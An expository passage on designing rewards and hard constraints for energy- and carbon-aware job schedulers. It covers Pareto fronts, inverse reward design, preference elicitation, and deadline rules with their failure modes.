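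Liao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Operable Pareto Front*, built a model for tasks with many steps. Their simulated drones carry small servers and process data for people on the ground, and the operator can request any balance between energy and delay. Switching to a new balance takes 0.41 seconds of computation, at least 620 times less than optimising or training again. The model also receives the remaining energy budget at every step. When flying began to use 50% more energy partway through a flight, the model stayed within 0.6% of the budget.

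Deadlines get less protection in this system. Each missed deadline adds a fixed penalty to the delay total, and the researchers kept that penalty small enough not to dominate the rest. The operator can trade energy against delay but can't see or change the penalty. A menu has to list violations separately to reveal a badly set penalty.

### Policies that no weighting finds

A menu built from weighted sums can also leave out useful policies. Suppose the scheduler can't mix policies, and its options are to finish everything on time, to save 0.9 points per job with 20% of jobs late, or to save 1.67 points per job with 33% late. An operator with a 20% limit would want the middle option. That option beats finishing everything on time only if the penalty is below 4.5, and beats the 33% policy only if the penalty is above 5.75. No penalty satisfies both conditions, so training on a weighted sum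 would never produce this policy.

Liao and colleagues prove that, in general, no weighting selects a policy whose outcome lies inside the convex shape around all possible outcomes, as the middle option's does. They expect weighting to miss some policies in their own task because some of its choices are discrete and the drones' power use doesn't rise steadily with speed.

A search can find these policies by keeping every policy that no other policy beats on all measures at once. Liao and colleagues ran such a search and trained their model on the results. They labelled each example flight with the balance it achieved rather than a weight, so that a request corresponds to something the drones can do.

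### Treating the written weights as evidence

A designer who has to write down weights can still warn the agent not to take them literally. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, given the situations the designer had in mind. They assume that

probability of writing these weights ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour they produce in training)

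where β measures how good the designer is at choosing weights. Working backwards with Bayes' rule gives a range of plausible true rewards. The agent then chooses the behaviour that does best under the worst of them.

Suppose a designer sets the lateness penalty at 1.5 points in a simulation where waiting never saves more than 1 point. Any penalty above 1 would have produced the same punctual schedule, so an agent can infer little from the 1.5 except that the true penalty is probably above 1. A new tariff then raises the saving to 1.8. An agent that takes the reward literally starts finishing jobs late. An agent using inverse reward design also considers penalties of 3 or 10 plausible and plans for the worst case, so it stays punctual.

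The original experiments used a grid world in which a robot had to reach a target while preferring dirt to grass. The training map contained no lava, so the designer did not consider it, but lava covered 5% of the test map. In the simple versions, the robot reliably avoided the lava. In a harder version, the robot received 50 numbers for each square, none of which directly indicated lava. The method still helped, although less when the reward relied on a terrain classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

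Planning for the worst also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that might be good. The method requires solving a planning problem many times. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explains that it also assumes we know which rewards the designer could have written and how the agent would act on each.

When a penalty is too small, the more serious problem is the method's assumption that the written reward worked well in training. If jobs already ran late during training and nobody noticed, the method treats the late jobs as evidence that the designer didn't mind them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that their benchmarks don't meet this assumption, because the written rewards lead to very poor behaviour.

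Their own repair method pairs the trained agent's runs with runs of a reference policy. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, the method is biased toward lowering the score of the worse run rather than raising the score of the better one. For a scheduler, this could mean increasing the penalty for lateness. Within the budgets tested, the method matched or beat every alternative in all four environments, even with a random reference policy. But real operators would probably be less consistent than the simulated judges.

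Asking the operator about trade-offs before training avoids some of this guesswork. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, pose hypothetical choices, such as whether to accept one late job to save 500 kilograms of carbon. Each answer rules out some of the remaining weights, and the method picks questions that cut the rest roughly in half. If one late job is worth somewhere between 0 and 1,000 kilograms of carbon, ten answers would narrow the range to about 1 kilogram. The paper describes the theory and doesn't test the method on people. Because exclusions are permanent, one careless answer could rule out the right weights.

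### Taking the violating action away

If the operator would never knowingly accept a late job, the software can remove the option. In *CATS*, Chen and Zong (2026) simulate rules of this kind for short AI tasks such as generating text, images or video. Each task has a time limit, from 30 seconds for captioning an image to three hours for making a video. One rule keeps each task in its home region but may delay it to reduce emissions. It considers only start times that should let the task finish within its limit, then picks the one with the lowest predicted emissions. Because the rule doesn't weigh carbon against lateness, there is no lateness penalty to set incorrectly.

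Even so, in a simulated day with 600,000 tasks, 19,602 (3.27%) finished late. The rule had postponed only 2,427 tasks, and 97 of those were late. The other 19,505 late tasks had not been postponed. Chen and Zong explain that postponed tasks could jump the queue when their turn came, which pushed other tasks past their deadlines. The rule checked only the deadline of the task it was moving.

Postponing tasks cut emissions by only 1.7%, or about 1.7 kilograms for the day, compared with a rule that picks the cleanest hardware in the home region without deliberately postponing anything. That is less than a tenth of a gram per late task. The designer had not assigned lateness a weight, yet the resulting trade-off was worse than most operators would accept from a weighted sum. Moving tasks between regions cut emissions by 28% compared with the same rule, with no reported violations.

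### When the forecast is wrong

A hard rule depends on predictions, and some prediction errors do more harm than others. If the carbon forecast is wrong, a postponed job may run at a dirtier time than expected, but it can still meet its deadline. An error in the predicted running time or queue can make the job late. For example, a job that is due at six o'clock and should take two hours can wait until four under the rule. If it then takes two and a half hours, it finishes 30 minutes late. A half-hour safety margin would have prevented this, but it would also rule out some cleaner start times for every job.

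Chen and Zong's test included few forecast errors because it used historical carbon data, and the rules' plans used average running times measured beforehand. The violation rate could therefore be higher on a real cluster. Chen and Zong leave forecast errors to later work.

A checker can apply the same rule to a learning agent by inspecting each action and overriding any wait that would leave too little time. An agent whose reward still contains a small penalty may then postpone every job to the last permitted moment, when a slight forecast error would make the job late. Many jobs could also start at once and delay one another. Chen and Zong's rule caps how much work it can postpone, which reduces this bunching, but the caps didn't prevent the queue-jumping.

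### When no action complies

Sometimes every available action breaks the constraint, for example when a broken machine leaves too little time for a job, so the software needs a fallback. In Chen and Zong's simulator, the rule that picks the cleanest local hardware chooses the option with the lowest emissions when it can't meet a task's deadline. It ignores how late the task will be, so a task that could have been one minute late may end up an hour late.

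A priority order avoids this problem by comparing lateness first and using carbon only to break ties. If no option is on time, it picks the least late one. When outcomes are uncertain, though, a strict priority order gives tiny differences in risk too much influence. If starting now carries a 1.0% risk of lateness and waiting carries a 1.1% risk, the scheduler starts now, even if waiting would save 200 kilograms of carbon. The designer can treat risks within, say, half a percentage point of each other as equal, but must then choose that tolerance.

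Rules that check one action at a time also can't enforce a limit over a longer period. Liao and colleagues make this point about their drones' energy budget, which depends on how much the fleet has already used. The same problem applies to a promise that at most 1% of a month's jobs will be late. The checker has to count the late jobs so far and decide which of the remaining jobs may be late, so it still needs a way to compare how much each late job would save.
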